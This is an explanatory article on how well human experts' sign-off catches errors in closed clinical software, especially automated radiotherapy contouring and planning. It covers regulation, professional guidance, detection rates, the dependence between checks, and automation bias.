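# Human expert sign-off on the outputs of closed clinical software

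## What the reviewer signs and what the software shows

Much clinical software produces results that a qualified person must approve before anyone uses them on a patient. These programs outline organs on scans, compute radiotherapy plans, mark suspicious areas on medical images, interpret electrocardiograms, pick out abnormal cells in cervical samples and draft clinical text. *Sign-off* is the qualified person's recorded approval of the result. Laws, product labels and professional guidelines call for it in various forms, and hospitals rely on it to keep software errors from reaching patients.

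Most of these programs are *closed software*, meaning commercial products whose users cannot inspect or change the code, model or intermediate steps. The person who signs sees the result and some of the inputs, but not how the program got from one to the other. Whether such an approval protects patients can be partly measured. The most direct measurements come from radiotherapy planning, where researchers have put known errors into plans and counted how many the reviewers found.

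### One patient, from scan to treatment

External beam radiotherapy directs radiation at a tumour from outside the body, with the aim of giving the cancer a high dose and the healthy tissue around it as little as possible. A treatment plan consists of the machine settings intended to achieve this and the dose distribution that a computer predicts from them.

In this example, a man with prostate cancer attends a clinic that uses a product that does all of the planning computation itself. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a product, a future version of the Radiation Planning Assistant (a research system used in several error-detection experiments). The doses and margins come from that paper's planning protocol.

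He first has a CT scan. The oncologist's order states how he should lie, what will hold him still and how the scanner should run. A radiation therapist works through a checklist, then scans him in the treatment position. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a*, by Xia, Sintay and colleagues (2021) for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, gives an example checklist that includes the patient's identity, the treatment site and the signed consent form. Someone then uploads the images. According to *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), the released version of the planning system requires a user, such as a therapist, to approve the scan before planning can begin.

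The next step is to draw the *contours*, the outlines of the tumour and organs on a scan, which staff use to plan and judge the radiation dose. Drawing them by hand is slow. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), an information pack from England's health-technology assessor, clinical oncologists usually outline the targets, while technologists or radiographers may outline the "organs at risk", the healthy organs nearby. In the automated product, a deep-learning model fitted to many earlier scans draws all the contours. The person enters only which targets to treat, which for this man could be the prostate alone or the prostate with the seminal vesicles (small glands behind it) and the pelvic lymph nodes.

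Products differ in when someone reviews those outlines. Court, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access*, distinguish a two-step workflow, in which a physician reviews, edits and approves the contours before the software starts planning, from a one-step workflow, in which the software delivers the contours and plan together. The prostate prototype goes from request to plan without stopping for review, so the oncologist first sees the contours after the software has built a plan on them.

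The prescription is the oncologist's order for the dose. Under this protocol, the prostate receives 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in daily sessions, and the seminal vesicles and lymph nodes receive 47 Gy if the oncologist includes them. In the prototype, any clinical user can fill in the request form, but someone with an oncologist's access rights must approve it. Each number field accepts only values within a set range, which blocks large typing errors but lets through a wrong value that would be right for another patient.

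The same form has a field for the *target margin*. The prostate shifts between sessions, and therapists can't position a patient identically every day, so planners add a margin around the tissue to be treated. The enlarged volume is called the planning target volume, or PTV. The protocol sets a margin of 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 6 mm in every other direction, with 5 mm around the lymph nodes. A person enters the margin and the software expands the outline to match. Around a round prostate 4 cm across, a 3 mm margin enlarges the volume that gets the full dose by about half, and a 6 mm margin more than doubles it. On the screen, the margin appears only as a gap between two outlines, and the system's standard label for the PTV gives the dose but not the margin.

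Then the software computes the plan for volumetric-modulated arc therapy (VMAT), in which the machine circles the patient and reshapes the beam as it moves. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the machine settings to meet a list of dose goals, for example that 98% of the prostate PTV should get at least 57 Gy and that no more than 3% of the rectum should get 60 Gy. Coverage is measured against the PTV, whatever its size, so a plan can meet every coverage goal even if the margin is too small.

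In ordinary planning, a dosimetrist or physicist reviews each attempt, adjusts the goals and reruns the optimiser. The automated system works from preset goals. Its released version covers cancers of the head and neck, cervix and breast, as well as brain metastases. In the FDA (2023) clearance summary, the developer says users cannot easily edit the system's VMAT plans. If they do not approve a plan, they must delete it and make their own.

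The finished plan comes back as a PDF for review and as files that the clinic loads into its own planning system, where staff recalculate the dose. The oncologist looks at the contours, the target coverage and the dose to each organ, then approves the plan. Xia and colleagues hold the oncologist ultimately responsible for the quality of an accepted plan.

A medical physicist then carries out the *physics plan review*, a check of the finished plan before treatment. In the guideline's terms, this review concerns the plan's integrity more than its quality. The physicist confirms that the dose in the plan matches the prescription in the patient's record, that the planner used the right scan, that the calculation grid covers the important organs, and that a second dose calculation agrees to within 5%. Xia and colleagues' example list for this review has no item on the size of the target margin.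 The closest item is on their example list for the planner, a check that the PTV is "logical", meaning free of stray fragments.

On the day of treatment the therapists check again that the approvals are in place and that the machine settings match the plan. If someone has revoked an approval, treatment must not proceed.

### What an approval records

By the time this man lies down on the treatment couch, several people have between them approved the scan, the request form, the plan, and the plan again after the physics review. Each approval may leave little record. Hospitals exchange scans and plans in a common file format called DICOM, and DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024) specifies what a file records about its approval. The status is approved, unapproved or rejected, and an approved or rejected file also includes the reviewer's name, the date and the time. "Approved" means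 that the reviewer recorded that the object "met an implied criterion". The approval entry has no field for what the criterion was, what the reviewer looked at or for how long.

A more recent part of the DICOM standard, the *Content Mapping Resource* (2026), provides two codes for what a plan approval asserts, "Plan meets prescription" and "Plan QA (quality assurance) passed", and software makers can add others. Neither standard code covers whether the contours are right or whether the prescription was the one the oncologist intended. A file full of approvals is therefore good evidence that people signed, but weak evidence of how well they checked the plans. To assess that, someone has to test the reviewers or study what happened to the plans they approved.

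### What the reviewer can and cannot see

At the moment of signing, the reviewer of a radiotherapy plan usually has access to:

- The output: contours laid over the scan, a map of the dose, graphs of how much of each organ receives how much, and the beam settings. In an FDA (2025) summary from December of that year for RayStation, a widely licensed planning system from the Swedish company RaySearch, the maker claims that at approval "all necessary data is presented to the user".
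- The inputs, at least in principle. The scan and the prescription are at hand. The request form with the margin on it sits in the automated product, though, while the physicist works in the clinic's own planning system, and Court and colleagues designed their 2026 prostate experiment on the assumption that the physicist might never open the form.
- A summary report, with the prescription, beam settings, calculation method and any warning messages. Court and colleagues see no guarantee that users will review it.
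- Automatic warnings, in some products. MD Anderson, the Houston cancer centre that develops the Radiation Planning Assistant, describes separate algorithms that flag suspicious contours or plans for the user.
- The user manual, which Court and colleagues expect many users not to have read.

Reviewers cannot access the software's code. For example, an April 2025 summary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) lists RayStation's protections: a hardware-based licence to prevent copying, checks for tampering with the program files, and patient and machine databases that only users with administrator rights can open. Clinics can write scripts to run the program's functions, but the scripts cannot access the built-in safeguards against user error.

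Reviewers cannot see the training data either, although with some effort they can find a description of it. According to the 2023 FDA summary for the Radiation Planning Assistant, the developer had 3,495 CT scans of 3,288 patients, all treated at MD Anderson, for its main model of healthy tissue in the head and neck, and kept 174 of those scans out of training to test the model. A physicist in another country can read those figures, but she cannot look at the scans to judge how closely those patients resemble her own.

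The reviewer also does not see the intermediate steps, such as the plans that the optimiser tried and dropped. A planner who had run the optimiser by hand would know some of these, including which compromises between treating the tumour and sparing the rectum had failed. The software gives no reasons for its contours. If the lower edge of the bladder is 5 mm too high, the outline looks no different there than anywhere else. Court and colleagues (2024) attribute the system's contouring style to its original training data, which explains its general tendencies but not why this edge is where it is.

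Most of this software is closed, but there are exceptions. One of the eleven contouring products on NICE's list, OSAIRIS from Cambridge University Hospitals, is open-source. The Radiation Planning Assistant doesn't fit the definition neatly, because a cancer centre makes it rather than a company. But clinics use it only through its web dashboards, as *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (2026) describes, and much of its planning runs on Eclipse, a commercial system, so the person signing is in much the same position as with a company's closed product.

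### Three different jobs called review

People use the word "review" for at least three activities, and a reviewer can be good at one and poor at another.

To check the inputs, the reviewer must compare the scan, dose, targets and margin given to the software with a source outside it, such as the oncologist's notes or the clinic's protocol. If an input is wrong, the software produces a competent plan that follows the wrong instructions.

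To judge the output, the reviewer decides whether the contours and the dose are good enough to treat with. Chow, in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026), notes that this relies heavily on expert judgement and can involve subjective trade-offs. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, recommend a five-point scale: use as it is, minor edits that are unnecessary, minor edits that are necessary, major edits, and unusable. The second grade covers contours that the reviewer would have drawn differently but still accepts as they stand.

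Editing changes the output, and anyone can measure the change by comparing the contour before and after, so studies of routine use often count edits. But a contour that nobody edited may have been correct, tolerable, or barely looked at. The effort an edit takes also varies. Moving an outline before planning takes little effort, but in the Radiation Planning Assistant's simpler one-step plans, a user who edits the contours inside the system must also delete the plan.

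Some checks fall into more than one of these categories. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023) identifies three things people must verify before the system continues: the request form, the scan and the contours. The contours are an output of the first computation and an input to the second, so an undetected mistake in them affects everything after it.

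### Measuring whether review works

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates wrong outputs from right ones. The *detection rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. If 20 plans contain an error and the physicist stops 15 of them, the detection rate is 75%. *Specificity* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer passes. If 980 plans are sound and the physicist passes 882 of them, the specificity is 90%.

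Detection rate and specificity mean little without each other, because a reviewer who rejected every plan would have a perfect detection rate. If the two invented examples are combined as one clinic's 1,000 plans, the physicist raises 113 objections, of which 15 are right and 98 are false alarms. Fewer than one objection in seven points to a real error, even with a specificity of 90%, and colleagues who have to answer the objections may well stop taking them seriously.

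*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence against it. An oncologist shows this bias when she approves a computer-drawn outline that cuts off the top of the bladder, although she would have included the whole bladder if she had drawn it by hand. She could have found this error by looking for it, so it needs a different remedy from an error that no amount of searching would reveal.

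Evidence on sign-off needs to show how many errors reviewers catch and how many false alarms they raise. It also needs to show what affects these numbers, such as the reviewer's experience, the time available, the screen layout, or a second check by other means. Finally, it needs to identify the errors reviewers cannot catch because everything they see looks the same as it would if the software were right.

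## What laws, product labels and professional guidance require

Under American law, whether the FDA regulates clinical software depends partly on whether a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA regulates programs that analyse scans either way, and they reach the clinic with supporting test results and an instruction to review their output.

### The American exemption for decision support

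The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from an instrument such as an electrocardiograph.
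2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

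The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It contains the agency's interpretation of the statute and is not itself legally binding.

The fourth condition concerns what the maker intends and discloses. A maker does not have to prove that doctors do the review, but the FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the condition. The agency recommends that the software or its label name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain how to obtain them and how good the data must be. Makers should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of validation studies, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the patients in the data resemble her own. For each patient,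 the output should show the relevant facts, including any input values that were missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The FDA asks for the same background information whether or not the software is proprietary, and a maker can provide it without disclosing its code, so a closed product can in principle qualify. The FDA also warns against giving the reader too much detail and wants the information most important to the decision to come first.

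Two of the agency's hypothetical examples show how demanding the condition is. One program, which lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, passes because it identifies the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's data match their criteria, and indicates which expected data were missing. The other suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the medical record and the radiologist's findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and gives summary performance figures. It still fails because the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

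The contouring software in the prostate example would probably not meet that last standard, since it gives no reason for placing an edge where it does. But any contouring program fails the first condition anyway, because it analyses a scan.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not consider the fourth condition met when software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It links this to automation bias, which can lead someone to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (an error of omission). The agency considers both errors more likely when a decision is urgent.

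In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency removed this rule from the third condition but still considers urgency under the fourth. In one of their examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth condition and the agency regulates it.

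The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has still not defined "time critical", so developers whose products fall between those two examples have to guess. Lawyers at another firm, Cooley, raise a more basic objection in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, arguing that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the citation seems fair, but it does not show that automation bias is absent in medicine, which has to be tested in experiments on clinicians.

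### Why closed planning software is a device anyway

The first example on the FDA's list of regulated software is a program that uses a patient's CT or MR images to create an individual radiotherapy plan "for review by an HCP" (a health care professional). The agency gives three reasons for calling it a device: it analyses a medical image, its purpose is not to display, analyse or print medical information, and it produces a specific treatment directive. The agency doesn't cite the fourth condition, which concerns whether the professional can review the basis for the software's output. Under the FDA's convention for these examples, readers can assume that the software meets any condition the agency doesn't mention. A program like this would therefore be a device even if an expert was meant to review each plan and could fully review the basis for it.

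The same goes for software that detects abnormalities on scans, interprets electrocardiogram waveforms or counts cells on digital slides. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for text-generating software that drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from findings a radiologist has already written down, if the radiologist is to revise and finalise the draft. It does intend to enforce them if the software reads the image to produce the findings.

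The law leaves software outside FDA regulation only if users can review the basis for its output, but software that needs clearance does not have to meet this condition. The guidance does not set the requirements for regulated devices, which are covered by other rules. The relevant evidence for closed planning and contouring products is therefore their performance in testing and the instructions on their labels.

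### Clearance by testing and labelling

Such products commonly reach the American market through a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the device law. The maker argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, the maker may sell the new product, and the agency publishes a summary.

A recent example is AI Contouring, from the radiotherapy company Varian, which the FDA cleared on 10 July 2026. It outlines organs on CT and MR scans, as well as already diagnosed brain metastases. According to the FDA summary, customers must use it with other suitable software "to review, edit, and accept contours generated by AI Contouring", and its outputs are for "qualified and trained medical professionals". Together, these statements mean that a professional must review the contours before they are used for a patient,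 but they don't specify how to check a contour or how much time the check needs.

Varian tested the CT algorithm on scans from 469 people, comparing its outlines with hand-drawn ones. To enter the final product, a structure had to pass at least two of three tests: a Dice score not meaningfully worse than an earlier product's, an average distance between the two outlines' surfaces not meaningfully worse than the earlier product's, and an average user rating of at least 3 on a four-point scale. The Dice score is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

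An outline can pass these tests without being close to the hand-drawn one. The left hip bone had an average Dice score of 0.94. The lymph nodes of the left pulmonary ligament scored 0.39 but passed the Dice comparison because the earlier product had scored about the same. The right coronary artery scored 0.27 against the earlier product's 0.38 and failed that comparison, though it passed on surface distance. These figures exaggerate the clinical problem somewhat, since small or thin structures tend to score low because a slight shift removes much of the overlap. But a reviewer who knows only that the product has clearance can't tell that some structures' outlines need much more work than others.

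Varian also discloses that relatively few of the patients in its CT training and test data were under 50, and says "a more careful review for this age group may be necessary". The summary gives ages for only 74 of the 469 CT test subjects, and seven of those 74 are in the groups up to age 50. The disclosure is useful, but Varian leaves the reviewer to make up for this gap in the testing without explaining what to look for in a younger patient.

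The Radiation Planning Assistant's clearance relies more explicitly on the reviewer. The label requires users to import every automatic contour and plan into their own planning system "for review, edit, and final dose calculation". The FDA summary compares the product with its predicate, Varian's Eclipse, and repeatedly states under safety and effectiveness that users review and edit both systems' output.

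One of the test thresholds takes user review into account. For head and neck targets, the developer measured recall, the share of the reference target that the automatic outline covers. A low value means that the plan could miss part of the tumour. The developer required the 25th percentile to be at least 0.7, which allows up to a quarter of the outlines to cover less than 70% of the target. The summary includes a note beside this criterion that "the user is expected to review and edit contours". The threshold is reasonable for a draft that an oncologist will correct, but would be a poor one if she only glances at the outline. The listed acceptance criteria cover contours, doses and the position of the beam's centre point, but none of them measures how well users find a bad contour.

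### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

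Article 14 does not give users a right to inspect the code, so a closed contouring product could plausibly comply by providing good instructions, a display that helps users check the result and an easy way to reject it. It is less clear how much a clinician must understand for her oversight to count as effective, and a clinician who is aware of automation bias may still be swayed by it.

The Act as adopted would have applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. A 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's proposal for that law would have applied them to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

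### How professional bodies want the check done

Professional guidance covers the work itself in much more detail. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), written for UK clinicians, starts from the principle that whoever approves an automatic contour is ultimately responsible for its clinical use. The approver is usually a clinical oncologist, but a department may delegate the task to a radiographer or dosimetrist. In 2023, NICE had approved nine contouring products for use on the condition that a health professional review the contours.

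The College wants staff to review every contour, ideally before anyone plans the treatment. One-step systems, like the prostate prototype, do not follow that order. Reviewers should check the structures one at a time, on every slice and in all three viewing planes, beginning with the targets and the organs closest to them. They should use display settings that suit the organ, because the wrong brightness and contrast can make bowel gas look like fat. They should also look for the errors the clinic found when it first tested the system.

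Some of those errors are unlike any a colleague would make. The software may skip slices, leave holes in an organ, include part of the windpipe with the lung, or fail on a patient with a hip replacement or a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys fused into one). Automatic outlines also tend to be smooth and plausibly shaped, which makes mistakes harder to see. The College warns that this can cause *anchoring*, in which the existing outline unduly influences the reviewer.

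The College uses "automation bias" more narrowly, to mean that reviewers come to favour the software's output despite evidence or knowledge that it is wrong. To reduce the risk, it suggests checklists, training on when the system is unreliable, emphasis on human accountability, and displays of how uncertain the output is. It also suggests educating users about how the AI reasons. That is hard with a commercial product, since the College's own comparison of systems lists "black box" and unknown origin of the training data among the drawbacks of buying one. It advises departments to consider asking vendors how they trained the system.

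Under the College's guidance, reviewers need to edit a contour only if the change would affect the treatment plan. An error matters most where the dose falls off steeply, such as at the border between a target and a sensitive organ, and the same error elsewhere may be harmless. This gives a busy reviewer sensible priorities, but it means nobody can tell from an unedited contour whether the reviewer checked it. Departments can add some evidence by documenting the review with checklists or by comparing the automatic contour's volume with the approved one's.

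The College says that clinicians need protected time for this work in their job plans. It regards reviewing contours as a different skill from drawing them, one that requires extra training. It also wants reviewers to keep up their manual skills, if necessary by drawing some cases themselves. These demands are in tension with the main reason many clinics buy the software, which is to save time. The College notes that departments with that aim have to make sure checking and correcting don't take longer than drawing by hand.

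Time pressure is greatest in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff replan the treatment from a new scan while the patient waits. The College acknowledges that time is short but wants the same recommendations followed there. The FDA was less hopeful about urgent decisions in its guidance on decision support, but that view does not apply here because contouring software is already a device.

Testing before first use cannot replace the daily check. The College recommends testing at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, but concedes that so few cases can miss rare failures. A failure that affects one patient in 100 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 cases. The College considers clinician review the only method that can catch these one-off failures. It therefore relies on clinicians to spot errors they may never have seen, in a system that has usually been right.

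After installation, departments should rerun the system on a library of test scans at least once a year and whenever imaging equipment changes. This can detect a slow decline in the software's performance that clinicians have got used to, which the College calls review fatigue.

The most detailed American recommendations for the physicist's review of the finished plan come from Task Group 275 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, published as *Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review in radiation therapy* (Ford, Conroy and colleagues, 2020). The group analysed how treatment can go wrong, ranked the possible failures by risk, and surveyed physicists about what they currently check. It identified 112 high-risk failures for the review before photon and electron treatments alone. It then drew up tables of recommended checks for reviews before, during and at the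 end of treatment, along with suggestions for software vendors. Physicists can use the ranking to decide where to direct their attention. Researchers have separately tested how often physicists find errors by planting them in plans.

### What public documents disclose

A reviewer who wants to follow this advice needs to know where a product is weak, and public documents often omit this information. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the published records of 692 devices. About 82% of the records did not give the age of the study subjects, and fewer than half provided detailed performance results. Varian's summary is unusually informative by comparison, because it includes tables for each organ and a warning about younger patients.

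Public documentation appears no better in Europe. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation for 14 radiology products sold in the European Union against 55 questions about development, testing and limits of use. The median score was 29% of the available points, and the highest was 61%. Information about training data was among the main gaps. Both studies cover only public information, and a hospital that buys a product may receive more from the vendor under contract.

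More complete documents would still describe the software and the duty to review its output, but not how well reviewers do it. The Royal College mentions deliberately introducing errors as one way to assess reviewer bias, but does not include this among the tests it requires before clinical use. A clinic can therefore comply with the label, complete the College's mandatory tests and have a signature on every plan without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

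## What theory predicts about a final human check

The share of errors that reviewers catch matters because it determines how many errors reach patients:

errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 plans a year, 20 of them (2%) contain a serious error, and the physicist who reviews them detects 67% of those errors. She misses 33% of the 20, so an average of 6.6 flawed plans a year go on to treatment. The figures in this and the other worked examples below are hypothetical, although physicists did find 67% of the errors planted in one experiment.

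By this formula, halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the share of errors the reviewer misses. Either change would leave 3.3 errors. The formula assumes that reviewers correct whatever they find and never turn a good plan into a bad one.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Now the clinic adds a second physicist, who also has a detection rate of 67%. If her misses are unrelated to her colleague's, she finds 67% of the 6.6 remaining errors and leaves 2.2, so together they catch 89% of the errors. But if she finds only 20% of what her colleague missed, 5.3 errors remain and the combined detection rate is 74%, even though the clinic pays for the same amount of extra work.

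Two people looking at the same screen will probably leave closer to 5.3 errors than 2.2, partly because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors are easy, with a detection rate of 94%, and 10 are hard, with a rate of 40%. Each physicist still finds 67% overall, but almost all the errors left after the first review are hard, and the second physicist finds only 40% of those. That leaves 3.6 errors, even if the two physicists never speak to each other. If everyone can see the same two-thirds of the errors and nobody can see the rest, the second review finds nothing new.

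Visual search experiments offer some support for this. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same displays twice. When a display mixed two kinds of target, they missed the same kind both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. The same person looked both times, so the result shows that some targets are persistently hard to find but doesn't measure how much two people's misses overlap.

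Reviewers can also share a wrong idea of the situation. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper on estimating human error in nuclear plants, argue that errors become linked when people rely on the same indications and the same mistaken interpretation. Replacing one crew with another doesn't guarantee independence, because both may have learned the same habits. New information can break the link if it changes how people understand the situation. They make an exception for slips. If the first physicist understood the plan but skipped a slice of the scan, that doesn't make her colleague more likely to skip it, whereas if she misunderstood the clinic's protocol, her colleague may well have the same misunderstanding.

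Second checks are often less independent than the rules intend. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), an article from a safety consultancy, summarises a study of mandatory double-checking when nurses give medicines. Staff carried out the double check more than 90% of the time, but the two people worked independently in only about 1% of cases. A checker who has been told what the answer should be tends to look for confirmation. A physicist who sees a colleague's approval before opening a plan is in a similar position.

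Engineers have a formula for this overlap. It comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear plants. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine its five equations into one:

chance that the second check fails after the first has failed = a + (1 − a) × k

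Here k is the second check's failure rate on its own, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If k is 33%, the clinic's 20 errors would turn out as follows.

| THERP level | Degree of dependence | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 33% | 2.2 |
| Low | 5% | 36% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 43% | 2.8 |
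| High | 50% | 66.5% | 4.4 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 6.6 |

The second physicist who finds only 20% of her colleague's misses corresponds to a dependence of about 70%, between high and complete.

Yang and Park point out that the table's degrees of dependence had no documented basis when the handbook appeared, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Their own estimates, from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, range from about 20% to 100% for different pairs of actions. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, both actions failed in only one or two of those, and the pairs were successive steps by the same operator. The equations are useful for showing how quickly dependence reduces the value of a second check, but researchers have to look at a real clinic's incident records to find out how several checks perform together there.

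### What kind of error the reviewer faces

Some errors are visible in the output. For example, the software might include part of the prostate in its outline of the rectum. The scan under the outline shows the true boundary, so a reviewer can find the error by looking carefully.

A reviewer can catch other errors only by comparing the output with a separate source. Suppose the oncologist prescribes treatment for the prostate and the pelvic lymph nodes, but the person who fills in the request form selects only the prostate. The software returns a good plan for treating the prostate alone. The physicist will see the problem if she compares the plan with the prescription, but not if she just spends longer studying the dose map.

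Other errors are not visible in the output. A planning system predicts the dose from a mathematical model of the treatment machine's beam. If that model is wrong for narrow beams, the system might display 60 Gy in the prostate when the machine will deliver 54 Gy. The dose map looks the same as it would if the model were right, and no document in the patient's record contains the true figure. To find the error, someone has to measure the beam or recalculate the dose with a program that has its own beam model. A second program built on the same faulty beam data could produce the same wrong dose.

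The mix of errors limits how many a physicist can catch by studying the output alone. Suppose 12 of the clinic's 20 errors are visible in the output, 5 are visible only when the plan is compared with the prescription, and 3 are not visible at all. A physicist who studies only the output and finds 90% of the visible errors catches 10.8 of the 20 on average, a detection rate of 54%. Finding every visible error would raise that rate to only 60%. A second physicist reviewing the same output could add at most the remaining 1.2 errors, while someone who compared every plan with its prescription could add up to 5. A clinic with a spare hour per plan would do better to spend it on that comparison.

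Software makers can change which errors a reviewer is able to catch by changing what the review screen shows. If the screen showed the oncologist's original prescription next to the plan, anyone who read both could see that the lymph nodes were missing. Copying the request form onto the screen wouldn't reveal the omission, because the form contains the mistake.

### What false alarms cost

A reviewer can also raise her detection rate by objecting to more plans. Suppose she becomes so cautious that she finds all 20 errors, but with a specificity of 63%. She then also flags 37% of the 980 correct plans, or about 363 false alarms. Only 20 of her 383 flags, about 5%, are right.

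With errors this rare, each percentage point of specificity she loses adds about ten false alarms, half the number of real errors in the whole year. Laboratories have the same problem with programs that look for rare mistakes such as mislabelled blood samples. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends judging such programs partly by how many alerts they raise per specimen tested and how much manual work follows.

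Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. The cautious reviewer catches 6.6 more errors than a physicist who finds 67% of errors at 90% specificity, but raises 265 more false alarms, or about 40 for each extra error caught. If each false alarm takes half an hour to resolve, the clinic spends 20 hours per extra error. That seems worthwhile to prevent a serious overdose, but not to correct an outline in a region that receives little dose.

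### When weaker review is still good enough

Automation can make review worse and still reduce the number of errors that reach patients. Suppose people planning by hand make a serious error in 4% of plans and reviewers catch 67% of those errors. Out of 1,000 plans, 40 contain a serious error and 13.2 of those get through. If automation halves the error rate to 2%, 20 plans contain one, and detection could fall from 67% to 34% before more errors reached patients than with manual planning.

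In general, automation breaks even when

detection rate with automation = 1 − (manual error rate ÷ automated error rate) × (1 − detection rate with manual planning)

The result depends on how much automation improves the plans. If it reduces the error rate only from 4% to 3%, detection must stay at 56% or higher. If it reduces the rate to 1%, only 10 errors remain, so even with no review, fewer would get through than the 13.2 that did before. Detection can fall less in clinics with excellent reviewers. Where reviewers used to catch 90% of manual errors, halving the error rate allows detection to fall only to 80%.

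All of this assumes that manual and automated errors are equally severe. If the automated errors that get through do twice as much harm on average, the allowance disappears and detection has to stay at 67%. Automated errors may do more harm because a software fault can recur in every patient with the same unusual anatomy, whereas a tired planner may make a different mistake each time. But automation also avoids errors caused by fatigue and may remove some of the worst manual errors. The break-even formula can't show which effect is larger.

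Breaking even is also a low standard. A clinic that halves its error rate but lets detection fall to 34% still treats about 13 patients a year with seriously wrong plans, compared with 6.6 if detection had stayed at 67%.

### Why attention falls when the software is usually right

The break-even calculation treats the detection rate as independent of the error rate, but people may check less well because errors have become rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial process plants, where automatic controls did most of the work and a person had to notice when they failed.

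Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An expert could likewise tick a checklist or sign a plan without noticing what it says.

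She also questioned whether the person can do the checking. A company installs a computer because it makes some decisions faster or better than people can, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. That person can't follow each step and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her argument applies well to the optimiser in a planning system, since no physicist can retrace its many adjustments to confirm that it found the best plan. It is less convincing for contours, because an oncologist can judge for herself from a scan where the prostate ends.

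Bainbridge observed that manual skills decline without use. She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they gained by doing the job by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

The half-hour limit does not apply directly to plan review, because the physicist opens one plan at a time and has to make a decision about it, rather than watching a control panel. Bainbridge's design recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously is still relevant. Contouring software often fails in ways that are hard to notice, because its mistakes are smooth and plausible.

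In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on *complacency*, which here means checking an automated system too little. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model to explain both.

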